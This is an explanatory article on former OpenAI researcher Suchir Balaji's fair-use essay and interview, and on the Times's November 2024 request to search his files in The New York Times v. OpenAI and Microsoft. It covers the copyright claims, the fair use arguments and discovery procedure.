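# Suchir Balaji's role in The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

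## The lawsuit and the legal terms needed to follow it

Suchir Balaji was a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and helped gather the text OpenAI used to train its models. He left in August 2024 and argued publicly that October that training ChatGPT on copyrighted work was not fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying. On 18 November 2024, lawyers suing OpenAI asked a federal court to order a search of Balaji's files for evidence. Balaji died later that month.

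### What the Times alleged

The New York Times Company sued Microsoft and a group of OpenAI companies on 27 December 2023. Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI and, according to the Times, supplied the computing system OpenAI used to train its models. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), lists six claims in the original complaint: direct copyright infringement, vicarious infringement (profiting from infringement one has the power to control), contributory infringement (helping others to infringe), removal of copyright notices and similar identifying information, unfair competition, and trademark dilution.

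The allegations cover two stages, training and output. The Times says that during training, OpenAI scraped enormous amounts of text from the internet, including Times articles, stored copies of it, and fed it through a large language model, adjusting the model until it could predict the next word of each article. At the output stage, the finished model answers users' questions, and some of its answers allegedly repeat articles almost word for word or summarize them closely. The distinction matters because a copy made for training exists whether or not any later answer resembles the article.

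The New York Times (2026), in a marked-up draft of an amended complaint, accuses the companies of building "products that substitute for The Times and steal audiences away from it." The Times is alleging market substitution, which is harm to a work's market because people use the copier's product in its place. It seeks billions of dollars in damages and a permanent injunction. It also alleges, in a paragraph carried over from an earlier version of the complaint, that the infringement was willful.

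Other publishers brought similar suits: the Daily News and seven sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting (which publishes *Mother Jones*), The Intercept, and Ziff Davis (which owns CNET and PCMag). Together with the Times, they are the News Plaintiffs. In April 2025, a dozen cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The combined litigation also includes a suit by book authors, led by the Authors Guild, which has its own evidence and motions.

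The Times's case has narrowed since 2023. Judge Stein dismissed the unfair competition claim in April 2025 but let the main copyright claims proceed. In June 2026 the Times dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI. The law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), attributed that decision to a Supreme Court ruling, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, on the intent such a claim requires. On 6 August 2026 Judge Stein permanently dismissed the contributory claims over users' infringement and the trademark dilution claims, and refused to let the Times add new contributory theories against Microsoft. The claims for direct infringement, vicarious infringement and removal of copyright information remain.

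### The fair use defense

Both companies answer that training on news articles is fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, which a judge weighs together:

- The purpose and character of the use: whether the copier put the work to a new purpose, which courts call a "transformative" use, or repeated the original purpose, and whether the use was commercial.
- The nature of the copyrighted work: whether it is mainly factual or mainly imaginative, since copyright protects a writer's expression and leaves the facts free for anyone.
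- The amount used: how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was, in relation to the whole.
- The effect on the market: whether the copying harms the market for the work or its value, including through market substitution.

OpenAI argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it used the articles for a different purpose than the journalists, who wrote them to engage readers, whereas OpenAI extracted broad patterns of language and facts about the world. It relies on two decisions from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which federal judges in California found that training on books was transformative. The News Plaintiffs reply that a chatbot that tells people the news serves the same purpose as a newspaper. According to a summary of their brief in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the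 court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they add that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalize, which would leave the copying without a justification. Axios reports in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* that the Times also argues the California cases differ from this one because the authors in those cases did not show that AI outputs competed with their books, and that a New York court should look first to the Supreme Court and to its own appeals court, the Second Circuit.

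The parties argue less about the second and third factors. On the second, OpenAI calls the articles published and highly factual, and points to some that contain very little expression, such as sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. The Times describes its journalism as expressive and original. On the third, the amount used, the News Plaintiffs stress that the companies copied whole articles. OpenAI responds that this was reasonable for training because it designed its models not to display the protected text. *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which binds Judge Stein, supports OpenAI on this point. In that case, the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan entire books for a search tool that showed users only snippets.

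Most of the two sides' numbers concern market effect. OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' works, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to extract text from the models and, by OpenAI's account, obtained partial reproductions of under 2.6 percent of the works. Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, compared people's browsing before and after they started using ChatGPT and found no effect on visits to the publishers' sites.

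These are a litigant's figures, though the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates of verbatim copying. How much they matter depends on what kind of harm counts. A count of verbatim matches leaves out readers who get the substance of an article from a chatbot in the chatbot's words. OpenAI says copyright law does not protect against losing such readers, because they took only facts, and it cites the Google decision in support. The News Plaintiffs say the defendants have the burden of disproving harm to existing and potential markets, including the market for licenses. They also argue that cheap machine-written news will crowd out the original. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, reports their calculation that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices.

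A separate dispute concerns ChatGPT's web browsing, in which the system fetches current pages to answer a question. OpenAI argues that this is also fair use and that, if it is not, publishers who did not block its software gave implied permission.

### Discovery and custodians

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Much of it happens out of public view. When Judge Stein let the Times's main claims go forward in March 2025, NPR reported that the coming evidence gathering, including depositions of executives, would probably be confidential (*Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*, 2025). A document usually becomes public only if a party files it and the court leaves it unsealed, as happened with some internal OpenAI documents in 2026.

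Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery in the combined cases, has allowed extensive access to OpenAI's internal records. In March 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), she ordered the company to hand over portions of its president's journal and 88 million ChatGPT output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

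The publishers say they still have not received everything. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) describes a July filing in which the News Plaintiffs asked for penalties against OpenAI. They accused it of obstructing access to datasets and chat logs and of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search them. The request was still pending in September, when the publishers told the court that their claims over OpenAI's outputs could not be decided until it was resolved.

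A custodian is a person whose emails, messages and files a party must search in discovery. Companies don't search every mailbox for every lawsuit, so the two sides normally negotiate a list of custodians and search terms, and a judge settles what they cannot agree on. Both sides want a say in the list because it largely determines which internal conversations the other side will see. Many custodians never testify, and many have nothing in their files that either side ends up using. A former employee can also be a custodian, since the employer often still holds the account.

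### Summary judgment and where the case stands

Summary judgment is a ruling without trial on points where no material fact is in dispute. If the evidence on a material fact could reasonably support either side, the judge must leave that fact for trial. Both sides can ask for summary judgment on the same question, as OpenAI, Microsoft and the News Plaintiffs did on 4 September 2026.

OpenAI wants a ruling that its training and web browsing were lawful and that the claim over copyright information fails. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* summarizes Microsoft's parallel position on the model behind its Copilot assistant. The News Plaintiffs want the judge to reject fair use and find the companies liable, but only for articles that closely match text in the defendants' copies. An article from the Times or the Daily News papers meets that test if 80 percent of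 its three-word sequences appear in the copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Works below the threshold would go to a jury. The News Plaintiffs have identified more than 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says there is no evidence that it copied roughly 4.5 million of them.

On 6 November 2026, Judge Stein admitted 56 briefs on the motions from people and organizations outside the case, an unusually large number. The Justice Department had filed a brief backing OpenAI the day before. Supporters of the plaintiffs included the News/Media Alliance and the Copyright Alliance, while supporters of the defendants included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association. Others, such as the Wikimedia Foundation, took neither side. Wikimedia told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not,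 as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The motions were undecided when Hendrix wrote on 11 November 2026, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December. Axios expected a decision within months on whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. The law professor Matthew Sag, who filed one of the neutral briefs, points out in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the ruling will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training a language model is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

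### Willful infringement and what it costs

If the fair use defense fails, the copyright owner may ask for statutory damages, which do not require proof of actual losses. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act ordinarily allows between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and the judge or jury sets the amount. If the owner proves that the infringement was willful, meaning done knowingly or in reckless disregard of the owner's rights, the maximum rises to $150,000 per work.

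A work is generally eligible if its owner registered it before the infringement began or within three months of publication. For 1,000 eligible works, the ordinary maximum is 1,000 × $30,000, or $30 million, and the maximum for willful infringement is 1,000 × $150,000, or $150 million. The extra $120 million depends entirely on the defendant's state of mind. A finding of willfulness permits a larger award but doesn't guarantee one, because the minimum is $750,000 either way.

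Total damages depend on the number of works as well as the rate. The Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and the parties disagree about whether each newspaper article counts as a work or only each issue does. If the 1,000 articles in the example came from 50 issues and each issue were one work, the willful maximum would fall from $150 million to $7.5 million. The News Plaintiffs have asked Judge Stein to rule that each article counts separately for damages. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles. If each one qualified separately, even the ordinary minimum would be about $4.5 billion.

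PPC Land does not list willfulness among the rulings the publishers seek in their September motion, and disputes over state of mind often go to a jury. For fair use, experts can measure how much text a model reproduces or whether a newspaper lost readers. Proof of what OpenAI knew has to come largely from inside the company, through messages in which staff discussed copyright, warnings that managers received, and reasons they gave for using one source of text over another. OpenAI can answer a charge of willfulness by showing that it reasonably believed its copying was lawful. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have good reason to seek the files of people who chose and collected the training data, especially anyone who had come to doubt that the copying was legal.

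## Balaji's essay and interview, and how they matched the Times's claims

### What Balaji worked on and told the Times

Balaji spent nearly four years at OpenAI, his first job after university. He worked on WebGPT, a research model that searched the web and wrote answers with citations. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who recruited him, later wrote that the project would not have succeeded without Balaji. He also helped gather and organize the internet data that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

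That job gave him first-hand knowledge of things outsiders could only infer, such as which sources the GPT-4 team collected, how it collected them, and what the people doing the work thought about copyright. But his public argument was mostly about readers and fair use, and the job gave him no special knowledge of whether ChatGPT was taking readers from publishers or how a judge would apply fair use.

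On 23 October 2024, The New York Times published an article by its technology reporter Cade Metz, based on a series of interviews with Balaji. The newspaper had sued OpenAI ten months earlier, so it was reporting criticism of its opponent in court. Balaji told Metz that OpenAI was breaking copyright law and that chatbots were destroying the commercial prospects of the people and businesses whose work was used to train them. "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company," he said. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law* also quoted this remark.

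Balaji also said he had thought of the data work as a research project and had not expected it to end in a commercial chatbot, according to PetaPixel's *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company's Data Scraping Practices* (2024). "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he told Metz. This is the closest the interview came to evidence of OpenAI's state of mind, which matters for willful infringement, but a jury might take it either as carelessness about copyright or as a sincere belief that copying for research was lawful. It doesn't show that anyone warned OpenAI's managers. Garfinkle and Schwartz (2025), in *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*, write that Balaji disclosed no new inside information and that friends did not remember him raising concerns about OpenAI's approach to copyright.

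OpenAI replied that it trained its models on publicly available data and that fair use protected this. An article on a public website is still under copyright, so the data's public availability does little to settle whether the training was legal.

### The evidence of market substitution

Balaji argued his case more fully in an essay, *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (2024), where he went through the four fair use factors for ChatGPT. He posted it on his own website, and it is dated the same day as the interview.

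Balaji opened his essay by conceding that generative models rarely produce outputs substantially similar to anything in their training data, so he placed the legal problem in the copies that a company makes during training. His argument supports the Times's claim about training but weakens its claim about outputs, because he agreed with OpenAI that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles word for word.

He began with the fourth factor, market effect. OpenAI had not published its training data, so he looked elsewhere for signs of harm. His main evidence was a study, "The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities", which found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12 percent after ChatGPT's release. People also posted fewer questions, and the average age of the accounts asking them rose, which suggested that newer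 members were leaving or not joining. Balaji noted that the study found no similar decline on Reddit. His other example was Chegg, a homework-help company whose shares fell 40 percent after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. He added that he was not claiming OpenAI had trained on Stack Overflow or Chegg.

This evidence shows that a chatbot can draw people away from a site that answers questions. That makes the Times's theory more plausible, but the evidence isn't about newspapers, and the Times has to deal with evidence about its own readers. OpenAI points out that the Times has more subscribers than ever and passed its goal of 12 million in 2025. It adds that more than 95 percent of the Times articles in the suit appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Learning from ChatGPT what a 1975 article said does not in itself make someone lose interest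 in today's paper.

Balaji's second argument on market effect was that if a market for training licenses exists, a company that trains without a license deprives the copyright owner of income. He cited agreements that OpenAI and Google had signed to use data from Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. This argument closely fits the Times's position, and two of his examples are news organizations. But it can become circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law requires the copier to pay one, and that depends on whether the copying is fair use.

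The Times did not need Balaji to make either argument, and had already accused OpenAI of building substitutes for its journalism when it sued in December 2023.

### Whether ChatGPT serves a new purpose

Harm to a work's market does not always defeat fair use. As Balaji explained, a hostile review that quotes a book may reduce the book's sales, but it does not replace the book. He traced this distinction to *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case about a biography of George Washington, in which the court contrasted fair criticism with copying meant to "supersede the use of the original work".

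Balaji's main modern authority was *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court tied the first fair use factor to substitution. Under that decision, the factor will probably count against fair use if the new use is commercial and its purpose is the same as the original's or very similar, unless the copier has some other justification. Balaji thought it hard to name a single purpose for a product as broad as ChatGPT, so he asked instead whether it harms markets by producing substitutes or only indirectly, as a critic might.

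He answered with the example of a programmer who wants to know why a computer gives 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, and who can ask ChatGPT or search Stack Overflow. The two answers are worded differently but serve the same need. Balaji added that substitution is a matter of degree, since a general explanation of how computers store decimals would also answer the question for a reader willing to do some of the thinking.

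This part of the essay is closest to the News Plaintiffs' later case. According to Digital Content Next, a trade group for publishers, the plaintiffs' summary judgment argument opens with substitution and cites *Warhol*. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) quotes from their motion a remark by Microsoft's lead counsel that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" and do not just return links. Balaji made the same point with his programming example. The publishers did not necessarily take the argument from him, since any lawyer arguing against fair use after 2023 would start with *Warhol*.

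He discussed the second factor, the nature of the work, only briefly. He wrote that most text on the internet has some copyright protection, so this factor was unlikely to give fair use much support. This point did little to help the Times, because news is more factual than fiction and OpenAI relies on that difference.

### Measuring what an output owes to the training data

The third factor is how much of a work the copier took. Balaji thought this could be measured by the inputs, in which case OpenAI took everything because it copied whole works, or by the outputs, in which case it took almost nothing because ChatGPT rarely repeats a text. The News Plaintiffs rely on the first reading, which needs no mathematics. Balaji wanted to show that even the reading based on outputs did not clearly favor OpenAI.

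Balaji's premise was that copyright protects an author's creative choices, and that information theory can count choices. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, in bits. One bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. If a reader could always guess the next character, the entropy would be zero. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

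Let X be the training data and Y a collection of the model's outputs. The information that they share, called mutual information, is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the outputs when nobody knows which data went into training, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the training data is fixed. If knowing the data makes the outputs much easier to predict, the two share a lot of information. Balaji then divided by the entropy of the original to get what he called relative mutual information, or RMI:

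RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X)

A researcher can estimate H(Y|X) from a finished model and, with more difficulty, H(X) from human writing. H(Y) is out of reach, because it would mean averaging over every dataset OpenAI might have used. Balaji got around this by assuming that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X), in other words that the outputs of models trained on all those possible datasets would be at least as varied as the original text. Putting H(X) in place of H(Y) then gives a minimum:

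RMI ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

If English carries 0.95 bits per character, a figure Balaji used, and a chatbot's answers carry 0.19, the minimum is 1 − 0.19/0.95, or 80 percent. It would be 68 percent with Shannon's lowest estimate for English and 85 percent with his highest.

In one demonstration, Balaji trained GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on some of Shakespeare's works. After one pass, the model responded to the prompt "First Citizen:" with new but incoherent lines. After five, it mixed memorized lines with new ones, and after ten, it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus*. In another demonstration, he measured a few ChatGPT answers and estimated that between 73 and 94 percent of their content corresponded to information in the training data. He attributed these figures mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward answers that people prefer.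 This reduces invented facts but also makes the wording more predictable.

### Objections to the mathematics

Balaji pointed out the weakest assumption in his estimate. He wrote that training on human preferences might make H(Y) smaller than H(X), which would make his percentages too high. In an extreme case, a chatbot might reply "I don't know" to everything, whatever text it was trained on. Its outputs would have zero entropy, so the formula would give 100 percent, even though they contained no information from the training data. Predictable answers can come from memorized text or from a standard way of answering.

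The percentages also don't quite fit the third factor, which concerns how much of a particular work the copier took. They compare entropy per character, which makes them look like the share of an answer that comes from the training data. A 1,000-character answer can hold only a tiny fraction of a dataset of billions of pages, and a high score does not identify any article as the answer's source.

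Researchers could reduce both problems by training models with and without a given set of articles and comparing their answers, though this would be very expensive for a model the size of GPT-4. Such experiments would not solve a third problem, which is that entropy does not distinguish protected expression from facts, grammar and stock phrases. For example, ChatGPT may state the boiling point of water with near certainty because that fact, which copyright does not protect, appears on thousands of pages.

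Other papers discuss the same gap. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) describes several proposed measures of infringement, but notes that a copyright owner who sues over an output must prove both access to the work and substantial similarity to it. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) says substantial similarity is hard to define as an algorithm.

Balaji called his analysis "pretty rough" and described exact measurement as an open research question. He concluded only that the amount of information reaching the outputs was more than trivial. The Shakespeare test gives this modest claim some support, but a court would still have to decide how much of that information was protected expression.

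### Objections to the law

In Metz's article, Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, disagreed that services like ChatGPT infringe copyright, and Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, thought that settling the matter might take a new law. A few months later, Hulbert told Garfinkle and Schwartz that Balaji's essay read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer" without a thorough understanding of the subject. A second lawyer, who asked not to be named, told them that Balaji "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways". Their article does not identify a specific mistake that either lawyer had in mind. Balaji had said openly that he was not a lawyer.

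The programming example in Balaji's essay shows a serious gap in its legal argument. The explanation of why 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly wrong is a fact about computers. Stack Overflow's contributors can own their wording but not the explanation, which ChatGPT gives in different words. Balaji said that copyright protects creative choices, yet he counted every lost visit as market harm, including visits by people who wanted only the facts.

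Judge Stein has since applied this distinction in the Times's own litigation. OpenAI quotes his April 2025 opinion for the rule that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that OpenAI then tried to extend his ruling on news summaries to ChatGPT's summaries of books. He let the book authors' claim proceed, so a summary may still infringe, though a novel's plot has more protection than the events in a news report.

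Balaji's side can answer that a claim over training does not depend on any output, so similarity comes up only later, when the court asks whether competition from the outputs counts as harm. If it does, the reader who wanted only the facts may be relevant to that harm.

The other dispute is over which purpose to examine. OpenAI looks at the training copy, which it used to extract patterns of language. Balaji looked at the finished product and asked whether people used it in place of the originals. *Warhol* partly supports his approach, and trained lawyers have taken a similar view of the first fair use factor. Copyhype's *Not That Kind of Transformation* (2025) argues that a technology can transform the world without being "transformative" in copyright law, which requires the new use to relate back to the original work. On this point, Hulbert's description of Balaji as an amateur who had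 read up on the subject seems fair, but the charge of fundamental misunderstanding seems too strong.

### How the argument fared after 2024

Balaji wrote before any court had ruled on whether training a generative model was fair use. In June 2025, two California rulings contradicted his view of the first fair use factor. Judge William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes", and Judge Vince Chhabria took a similar view in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

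They also declined to count lost fees for training licenses as harm, for much the same reason that Balaji's licensing argument is circular.

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about how much competition from the models' outputs mattered. Alsup gave it no weight. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not alleged that any outputs infringed, and he compared their fear of competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many writers. Chhabria thought the harm could be decisive. He reasoned that a model trained on books might flood the market with new ones and reduce sales of the originals, even if no new book resembled an old one. He called this market dilution and expected that it would usually require AI companies to pay for training material. Meta won anyway because the plaintiffs in its case had barely argued the point and had almost no evidence for it. Lee (2025),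 a law professor who testified to a Senate subcommittee that July, observed that federal judges, as well as the parties, now disagreed on the question.

Chhabria's reasoning is the best support that Balaji's argument has received from a court. Both men held that an output can harm a work's market without copying its words. Chhabria worried about a flood of competing books, while Balaji worried about a single answer that saves someone a visit to a website. For news, the two kinds of harm overlap. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the News Plaintiffs quote Chhabria's suggestion that news articles may be especially vulnerable to this indirect competition. But Chhabria's discussion of dilution did not decide the case, and he acknowledged that the theory had never made a difference in an earlier one.

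The origin of the copies also mattered in *Bartz*. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Balaji's essay did not discuss how OpenAI had obtained its data, although he knew that part of the business best.

The US Copyright Office took a position close to Chhabria's in a report released in May 2025, a few weeks before the rulings. It accepted that outputs could dilute the market for the works used in training, even if they didn't copy those works. It went further than either judge on licensing, saying that unlicensed training can cause harm that counts against fair use where a market for training licenses exists or is likely to develop. Both points support Balaji's conclusions. But the report does not bind judges, and the federal government has since argued against it.

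The Department of Justice made that argument in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (1 September 2026), which urged Judge Stein to reject the idea of market dilution altogether. The Department treats training and output as separate uses. It says that training shows nothing to the public and so cannot replace an article for any reader, and that an output can compete with an article in the relevant sense only if it is substantially similar to the article's protected expression. The Department illustrates the danger of a broader rule with Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. It argues that, under Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway money each time she published.

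If Judge Stein accepts this, most of Balaji's argument about substitution fails, since he conceded that similar outputs are rare. But training and output are harder to separate than the Department suggests. OpenAI's defense of its training relies partly on what ChatGPT displays, just as the Second Circuit's ruling in *Authors Guild v. Google* relied partly on what readers could see. The Didion comparison also leaves out the scale and commercial purpose of OpenAI's copying, which a judge may weigh.

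Judge Stein has to follow the Google decision, but not the California rulings, the Copyright Office or the Justice Department. Balaji considered the Google decision less helpful to AI companies than people assumed. Google's tool helped readers find books, whereas ChatGPT can answer a question so fully that the reader never looks for the source. But the Second Circuit also considered a reader who needs only a historical fact and finds it in a snippet. It accepted that the author might lose a sale, but held that such a loss generally concerns something copyright does not protect.

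## The November 2024 request to search Balaji's files

Balaji's essay and interview were mostly about fair use. Less than four weeks later, the Times's lawyers asked for his files, mainly citing willful infringement, which depends on what OpenAI knew. They used a routine procedure for widening a search, and readers who don't know how it works can easily misread their letter.

### How a party adds a custodian

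To add someone to the agreed list of custodians, the plaintiffs first ask the company's lawyers. If the two sides can't agree, the plaintiffs write to the magistrate judge, who decides.

Under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party may obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, as confidential legal advice usually is. Proportionality factors include the money at stake, how much of the information only one side holds, and whether the burden of a search outweighs its likely benefit. In *Opinion & Order re Production of Text and Social Media Messages*, Wang (2025) required the side seeking the search to show both relevance and proportionality. She added that judges assess the two together, so highly relevant information can justify a more expensive search.

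Companies often object that an extra custodian would only produce duplicates. An email from Balaji to his manager would be in both mailboxes, so if the manager were already a custodian, the plaintiffs would gain nothing by finding it again. A new custodian is useful for material that no other custodian has, such as private notes, unsent drafts, or messages to colleagues who are not custodians. Lawyers asking to add a custodian therefore tend to say the person has "unique" documents.

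Once a name is on the list, the company's lawyers ask the custodian where he or she kept work material. They collect it, run the search terms, read the documents that contain them (the "hits"), and hand over those that are relevant and not privileged.

Much of what gets searched depends on how carefully lawyers question the custodians. The Daily News's lawyers told Judge Wang that they had interviewed each of its 19 custodians for about an hour or more. OpenAI sent most of its custodians a written survey. The plaintiffs complained that if someone used text messages for work but answered that none were relevant, OpenAI did not search that person's messages. Wang granted part of the plaintiffs' motion in December 2025.

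### Company files and personal papers

An OpenAI custodian's files are those that OpenAI controls, such as work email, internal chat and shared documents, even after the person leaves. In November 2025, book authors asked Wang to add Jack Clark and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020 and helped found Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders' Files* (2025), the authors argued that the search would be cheap because OpenAI had nothing from either person after 2020. Balaji's files could have covered nearly four years, including his work on the GPT-4 data.

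OpenAI does not normally control files that a former employee keeps at home or on a personal computer. A party that wants those files has to serve the person with a subpoena under Rule 45. A lawyer can issue one without asking the judge. If the recipient objects, the dispute usually goes to the federal court near them, which for Balaji would have been the one in San Francisco.

Judges may also tell a party to seek documents from its opponent before asking a non-party. In a California suit by book authors against OpenAI, the court told the authors to ask OpenAI for documents about its partnership with Microsoft, which was not a defendant, before asking Microsoft. Illman (2025), in *Order re Outstanding Issues*, was still dealing with the rest of their request to Microsoft in March 2025.

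The Times asked for OpenAI's files. Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers, describes Balaji as one of four additional "OpenAI custodians" in the request and does not mention a subpoena for his own papers. If he wrote to colleagues about his doubts over copyright, OpenAI probably had the messages, but a search of its systems would have missed doubts he worked out after August 2024, while drafting his essay. His friends did not remember him raising concerns about OpenAI's approach to copyright, so he may have developed his doubts only while drafting the essay.

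### The dispute over custodians in October 2024

The two sides were already arguing about the list of custodians when Balaji spoke publicly. Wang held a conference on 30 October 2024, a week after the Times published Balaji's interview. The next day, Wang (2024) issued an order covering both the newspapers' cases and the New York book authors' cases. In each group, the plaintiffs wanted to add people to the list. Wang called them "Disputed Custodians" and did not name them in the order.

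Wang put off the decision. She had already told the defendants to preserve these people's documents, and she now gave them until 13 November to report how many hits the existing search terms would produce in the disputed files. The lawyers were then to negotiate again using those counts.

For the newspaper cases, Wang also capped the search of the agreed custodians at about 500,000 hits in total. The News Plaintiffs counted 26 OpenAI custodians that November, which would average roughly 19,000 hits each. Hits from anyone added later would not count toward the cap, so the publishers could ask for more custodians without reducing the existing search. They still had to justify each addition, and Wang told both sides to keep Rule 26(b)(1) in mind when they discussed additional custodians.

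The Authors Guild, which leads the New York book authors' suit, wanted OpenAI to search the files of eight more custodians. They included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist; Jan Leike, a researcher who had left for Anthropic; and Qiming Yuan, who led work on the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Business Insider's *OpenAI's lawyer says there are too many files from Ilya Sutskever* (2024) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, Carolyn Homer, told the court the eight people's files came to more than 886,000 documents. Under OpenAI's own proposed search terms, they filled over 375 gigabytes, compared with 359 gigabytes for the 24 custodians already agreed, or about three times as much data per person.

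Homer also estimated that 71 percent of the material duplicated what the 24 already had. This was a fair objection to the cost, but it also helped the authors, because if the estimate applied to all 886,000 documents, about 257,000 would have been new.

### The letter of 18 November

On 18 November, the Times's lawyers asked for the files of four more OpenAI custodians to be searched, including Balaji's. They argued that his files would contain "unique and relevant documents" supporting the claim of willful infringement and other parts of the case. Proof of willfulness would raise the maximum damages for each work.

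According to Legal Dive, the Times had previously asked for the files of eight other current or former OpenAI employees, including Sutskever and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. These were probably the disputed custodians in Wang's October order. The Authors Guild wanted files from a different group of eight, which included Sutskever but not Lightcap.

The Mercury News, which is also suing OpenAI, reported that the Times had named at least 12 people in court filings, many of them past or present OpenAI employees. That fits Legal Dive's account of eight names followed by four more. The press reports do not identify the other three people in Balaji's group.

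They also leave out the letter's docket number and the name of the lawyer who signed it. The News Plaintiffs filed another motion on the same day, docket number 309 in the Times's case. But Wang describes that motion as a demand for text and social media messages from OpenAI's existing custodians, so there isn't enough evidence to identify it as the Balaji letter.

The reports also do not say whether the letter cited Balaji's interview or essay. The interview probably prompted the request, because he was not among the eight people the Times had asked for earlier. But his work on the GPT-4 data was reason enough by itself. The Times may have made the request when it did because Wang had barred new discovery letters from 23 November until the next conference on 3 December, which left only a few days to submit new names to her.

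The phrase "unique and relevant documents" closely follows the legal test, although it sounds like a description of evidence the lawyers had already seen. The California authors used almost the same words about another OpenAI employee in February 2025, and the New York authors said that Clark, Amodei and OpenAI's head of intellectual property had "unique knowledge". The Times's lawyers may have seen some of Balaji's messages in other people's files, but they were asking for his own files because they did not have them.

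The Mercury News wrote that the lawyers had named Balaji as someone who "had" the documents, while the Associated Press's *Ex-OpenAI engineer and whistleblower found dead at age 26* (2024) said that he "might have" them. The AP's wording is safer, since nobody has made public a document from his files that shows what OpenAI's managers knew.

### OpenAI's response and the missing ruling

The press coverage does not report OpenAI's answer to the request for Balaji's files. The company may have repeated the objections about volume and duplication it had made to the Authors Guild five days earlier, but those concerned different people. A researcher's account might have been much smaller than a co-founder's, such as Sutskever's, which would have weakened the argument about cost.

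The conference on 3 December, a week after Balaji's death, was the natural time for Wang to take up the request. OpenAI could still search his work account, but its lawyers could no longer ask him where he had kept files.

Wang settled several other disputes around that time. On 2 December, she ruled that California labor law did not stop OpenAI from producing its employees' work-related social media messages. At the conference the next day, she dealt with the News Plaintiffs' complaint that Microsoft was refusing to produce its Slack messages with OpenAI. Law360's *Judge: OpenAI Must Produce Social Media* (2024) also reports a ruling that the Times did not have to disclose its own use of AI tools.

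On 11 December, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang resets deadlines in Authors Guild, New York Times suits* (2024) said Wang had resolved "a hornet's nest of discovery disputes". She had also set aside 10 to 16 January 2025 for briefs on disputes ready for a decision. In May 2025, Judge Stein reviewed some of her rulings. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York lists two from 3 December 2024 in the Authors Guild case, but both rejected requests by Microsoft or OpenAI for information from the authors.

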